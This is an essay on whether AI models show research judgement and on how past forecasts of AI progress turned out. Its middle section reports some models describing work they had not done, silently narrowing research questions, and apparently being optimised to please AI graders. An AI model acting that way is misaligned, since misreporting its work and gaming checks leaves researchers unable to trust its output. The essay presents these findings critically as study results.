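In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also removed the fixed goal. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented chips to write its own paper on each question. The human researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

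The agents searched the literature, repaired broken software and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses resembled the authors'. The agents abandoned the most ambitious hypotheses after tests on small or artificial datasets, and built their papers on the negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

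An AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents responded by adding caveats. The failure was almost entirely one of judging what matters, because the reviewer had found many of the faults that the human graders considered most serious. It listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents treated all the complaints as about equally important.

The graders weren't neutral, because they knew an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers. Two papers is also a tiny sample, though GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team say success on checkable tasks has prompted speculation that AI will soon automate AI research. They think such tasks leave out much of what researchers do,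 such as backtracking and trying unconventional approaches.

Newer models still have some of these problems. Inc. Russia describes a test in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met every condition the scientists set, and 114 failed a check of scientific honesty, mostly because the models described work they hadn't done. In 21 cases, a model narrowed the question without saying so. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and also ranked first, so the ranking may be biased. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time.

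Epoch AI also tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have helped much.

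### Recognising a good idea

People who defend human judgement often mean the ability to tell a good idea from a bad one before anyone has tried it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested this ability with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 picked the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time.

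These figures depend on how Baig and colleagues turned experts' opinions into correct answers. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first they agreed with each other on 53% of pairs of proposals, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with 77% of those choices.

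In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the people could talk to each other and change their minds, while the models couldn't. The person who replied agreed, but argued that giving models more time to reason was a better equivalent. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%. People do have an advantage on this test, but only in agreeing with other people about the clearest cases.

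The models made some of their errors because they gave proposals too much credit for answering the question at the top of the page, which they were instructed not to do. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared a question.

Experts' opinions of an untried idea can also be a poor guide to its value. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, collected ideas from 49 researchers in language processing and from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other experts, who didn't know which ideas came from the AI, gave its ideas an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.8.

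The same team then tested the ideas in practice. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers were each randomly assigned one of the ideas and spent more than 100 hours carrying it out. Once reviewers could see the results, scores fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas finished ahead on many measures. Some of the AI's early lead had come from ideas that sounded better to experts than they turned out to be. A model that disagrees with experts about an untried proposal may therefore have misjudged the research, or it may only have failed to predict the experts' opinions.

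### Why the results clash

| Study | What the AI had to do | What decided success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Choose experiments towards a fixed goal | A measured score | 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a training method | A measured score | At most 15% of the human method's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open question | The original authors' grades | 2 and 1 out of 6 |
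| Baig and colleagues | Pick the better of two proposals | Confident experts' preferences | 60%, against 77% for people |
| Si, Yang and Hashimoto | Propose ideas | Reviews before and after trying them | More novel at first, then no better |

A measured score helps by letting a model correct its bad guesses within hours. But the models failed at Owen and Bye's task, which also had a measured score, probably because it required a new method, while published methods were enough to do well on Jaffe and Sherburn's task.

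The use of newer models doesn't fully explain the difference either. Opus 4.8 wrote both of the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' graders rejected, yet it scored 0.84 on *TasteVal*, close to the best expert's score. So the same model could choose experiments well when someone else had defined success, but fail to detect that it hadn't answered an open question.

Researchers can avoid relying on experts' opinions by comparing a model's choices with what happened later. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes a test in which a model must choose compounds or predict their properties as of some point in a past drug project. Many of its predictions are then checked against later measurements. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the marks. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did worse at choosing and predicting than at explaining results it already had. The problems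 come from published research, though, so the models may have been exposed to the outcomes of some of the projects.

None of these studies tests the ability to choose a problem to spend years on. Jaffe and Sherburn say they left out problem selection, and Kirgis and colleagues supplied the questions. The proposals in *TASTE* address different problems, but they are modelled on projects of about four months. *TastyBench* measured how good a choice was by how quickly papers gather citations, which partly reflects fashion. People may be better than AI at choosing what to work on, but hardly anyone has tested this.

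### A separate faculty, or slow feedback?

Some evidence suggests that judgement is a separate ability that doesn't come automatically with skill at solving problems. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. Hong's results fit this description. Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability, but on Epoch's own work Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

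Another possibility is that research judgement is ordinary prediction, and that models are bad at it when feedback is slow. A researcher who picks an experiment is predicting how it will turn out. AlphaGo could learn which moves deserved attention because every practice game ended in a clear win or loss. A line of research may take years to succeed or fail, and even then nobody knows how the alternatives would have gone.

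Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier ones, and asked them to predict each experiment's score. Models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the previous score and the best prediction that random variation allows. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, though this could be due to chance.

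Slow feedback could also explain why Astra is so uneven, without assuming that it lacks a separate faculty. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. If its training rewarded that, it would have had a lot of practice at passing checks and little at working out what a person needs.

But judgement must involve more than prediction. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. An experiment can show whose expectation was right, but not whether an important but risky project is better than a safe, modest one. A model could learn which of the two a particular researcher would choose. That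 would make it a good assistant to that researcher, but predicting the choice correctly wouldn't show that the researcher had chosen well.

I find no study here that rules out a separate faculty, but slow feedback explains more of the results, including the models' rapid progress on experiments that finish within hours.

Slow feedback hinders people as well as AI. A scientist completes only a limited number of projects in a career, so if people are still better than AI at choosing what to work on, they must be learning more from each project.

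## What experts predicted and how it turned out

Forecasting AI is another judgement with slow feedback, but people have been doing it since 1950, long enough to check many of their predictions. The record is poor. Experts often predicted advances decades too early, and several lived to see advances they had said would take a long time or never happen.

### Predictions of "soon"

Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying a machine after five minutes of typed conversation. That took about 25 years longer than he expected. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people held two five-minute conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, questioners picked it as the human 73% of the time.

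Herbert Simon made a bolder prediction in November 1957. He said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A program first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 30 years after his deadline. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question about the laws of logic that had been open since the 1930s. If the theorem has to be one that most mathematicians care about, his deadline was almost 60 years too early.

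In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They couldn't in 1985, and Hong's tests of AI on Epoch AI's own research tasks suggest that they still can't.

More recent forecasters have made the same kind of mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machine learning systems would read scans better within five years. Five years later, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of all code within three to six months. Six months later, the share was well under half.

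For *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and the experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. Forecasters kept putting it about 20 years away for half a century, so those dates can't have been based on much evidence.

### Predictions of "never"

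Dreyfus pointed out in 1965 that Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion had two years left and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His opponents in AI treated the game as a refutation. Dreyfus replied that he had only described the programs of 1965. He was right about his wording, but his description had gone out of date in two years. Simon's forecast was also wrong, since Mac Hack played only like a modest club player in 1967.

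In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. That same year, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19.

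Hofstadter responded to Deep Blue by saying that he had been wrong about chess but not about thought. He said a machine can play chess without thinking deeply, just as a plane can fly without flapping its wings.

When a computer succeeds at a task, sceptics often reply that the task was a poor test of insight, and they are often right. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, which no chess master does. A task may require insight from people only because they can't search that fast. But Hofstadter had chosen chess because he thought it required general intelligence. If people are often wrong about which tasks need insight, we should have less confidence in the next one they name. Hofstadter himself seems to have become less confident. In 2023 he said that language models were undermining some of his deepest beliefs about the mind.

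This record is a little unfair to sceptics because it tends to leave out the tasks they named that machines still can't do, such as LeCun's example of a car that drives itself anywhere.

### Kapor against Kurzweil

A bet avoids some of these problems because both sides have to agree beforehand on what would count as winning. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000, and the money will go to the winner's chosen charity.

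Their test is much harder than Turing's. Three judges each question the machine and three people, for two hours apiece. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. In the judges' rankings, it also has to seem at least as human as two of the three people.

Kapor argued that people learn through their bodies and emotions, and that a machine without them would eventually reveal that it was a machine. The bet is still open because Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations don't meet its terms. The two hours it requires leave plenty of time for follow-up questions that test understanding. However, a machine might also lose for reasons unrelated to insight, such as knowing too much or typing too neatly.

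### What the surveys asked

A survey evens out the quirks of individual forecasters, but the answers still depend on how the questions are worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents about tasks and others about occupations, and told both groups to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

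| What machines could do better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, without help | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it is 69 years later. The answers also change quickly. A year earlier, the 50% date for every task was 2060.

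Researchers gave more concrete answers about mathematics. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions with a $1 million prize for each. Their median date for the harder task was 2050, but OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on that list, in 2026. The people who build AI were too pessimistic by more than twenty years about when it would be capable of one kind of insight, finding new ideas.

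Sceptics more often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% of the 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question was only about scaling up current approaches, so someone who expected a new method to produce human-level AI within five years could have agreed with the 76%. It is also hard to say whether the answer has held up, because it is unclear whether "current approaches" includes the reasoning models and agents that have produced most of the progress since then.

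### A mathematician's forecasts

The forecasts of Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, are especially informative because he followed AI closely and tried to judge it fairly. In July 2025, after AI models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he considered whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

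In October 2025, traders in *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, a very small play-money prediction market, put the chance of no proof at 86%. They gave an 8% chance to people and AI solving it together and 3% to AI alone.

According to The Algorithmic Bridge (2026), AI ended 2025 better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. Litt said much the same in a January interview with Epoch AI. He put the hardest problems that models could solve at about contest level, the kind a strong student might finish in a couple of hours. When he asked models for ideas about open problems, the answers were almost always nonsense. He saw no sign yet of new techniques or research taste.

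This was a fair description of the published results. He forecast that AI would solve none of the Millennium problems by itself within ten years, and that people and machines together would solve at most one. Two were solved before the end of the year. Alpöge guided Claude on the Riemann proof, so only the Navier–Stokes solution counts against the forecast about AI working alone, unless the academic who disputes OpenAI's account is right.

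Litt had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need objects and theories that didn't yet exist. He also thought models were held back because they couldn't work on anything that takes a person six months. He did not think AI lacked a special faculty. Mathematicians talk about analogies and philosophies that guide them, but he suspected these might just be compressed versions of everything they had read.

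Litt changed his mind about a related question well before the big results. In March 2025 he had bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best of that year by 2030, giving him odds of three to one. Under the terms described in Besiroglu (2025), *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, the papers must be in number theory and good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal. The AI gets $100,000 of computation per paper and no mathematical guidance, and Litt is the judge.

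In January 2026 Litt still thought 25% was roughly the right chance of losing, though perhaps a little low. By February he expected to lose. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that he had misjudged what existing models could do, let alone future ones. By April traders on a play-money market gave Besiroglu a 63% chance of winning. Litt's admission is worrying for anyone who relies on expert opinion, because he was a specialist who tested the models regularly.

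Mathematicians tend to decide that a problem was easy once AI has solved it. To guard against this, Litt also suggested they ask whether the same proof would have excited them if a person had written it. He said he would be impressed by a new technique with no precursor he could find in the literature. The strange code in the Unique Games proof looks like such a technique, though specialists haven't finished examining it.

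In August, after the unit distance result, Schneier (2026) still judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*. That judgment was already hard to defend for solving problems, and the October results made it harder to defend. It may still be true of choosing problems and building theories.

### Forecasters who moved

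In 2024 François Chollet, a sceptic, argued that the industry's focus on language models had delayed AGI by five to ten years, according to Voss. He began to change his view when models started adapting to each new problem while they worked on it, which he dates to 2024, according to The Decoder. After o3's result that December, he wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating, as Willison records.

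Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-3, predicted in February 2026 that models would master it in about a year, according to a comment on Hacker News. Astra did it in September with OpenAI's settings, sooner than he had predicted. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he then brought forward his forecast for AGI. But his co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reports.

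Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has shortened his forecast even faster. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he expected it in two or three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He believes models still need to learn continuously, remember better and reason more consistently. His forecast is weaker evidence than Chollet's because he sells AI and has acknowledged that he sometimes uses urgent language to make governments pay attention.

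Some forecasters instead moved their dates later. Voss reports that in January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 because progress had been slower than he expected. The Guardian had described 2034 as his date for superintelligence, a higher standard, so part of the apparent delay may come from a change of definition. By October, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #190*, forecasts of when AI would start improving itself were moving back towards 2027. Forecasts that change this much within a year are probably based more on the latest news than on a stable theory of what AI still lacks.

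### Sceptics who did not

Three days after Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been slightly more careful, saying that people might one day look back on "this model" as the moment AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours, complaining that he had given no evidence or definition and arguing that high scores on particular tests don't show general ability, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

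In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, named ten tasks and bet on whether AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within a few hours, writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus thought Astra might be able to do one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

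Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped write a different definition of AGI, then switched to the ten tasks, some of which look more like superintelligence. The complaint that the tasks are too hard is fair. Hardly anyone can win a Nobel Prize, but that doesn't mean most people lack general intelligence. The complaint about timing is weaker, since Marcus made the bet almost two years before Astra and so didn't invent the tasks to exclude it.

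Hassabis has proposed a test that bears more directly on the dispute about insight. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. If no later writing had slipped into the training data, success would be hard to dismiss as search or as a small step from known results. Failure would be weaker evidence, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models are trained on, and the system might fail for lack of data.
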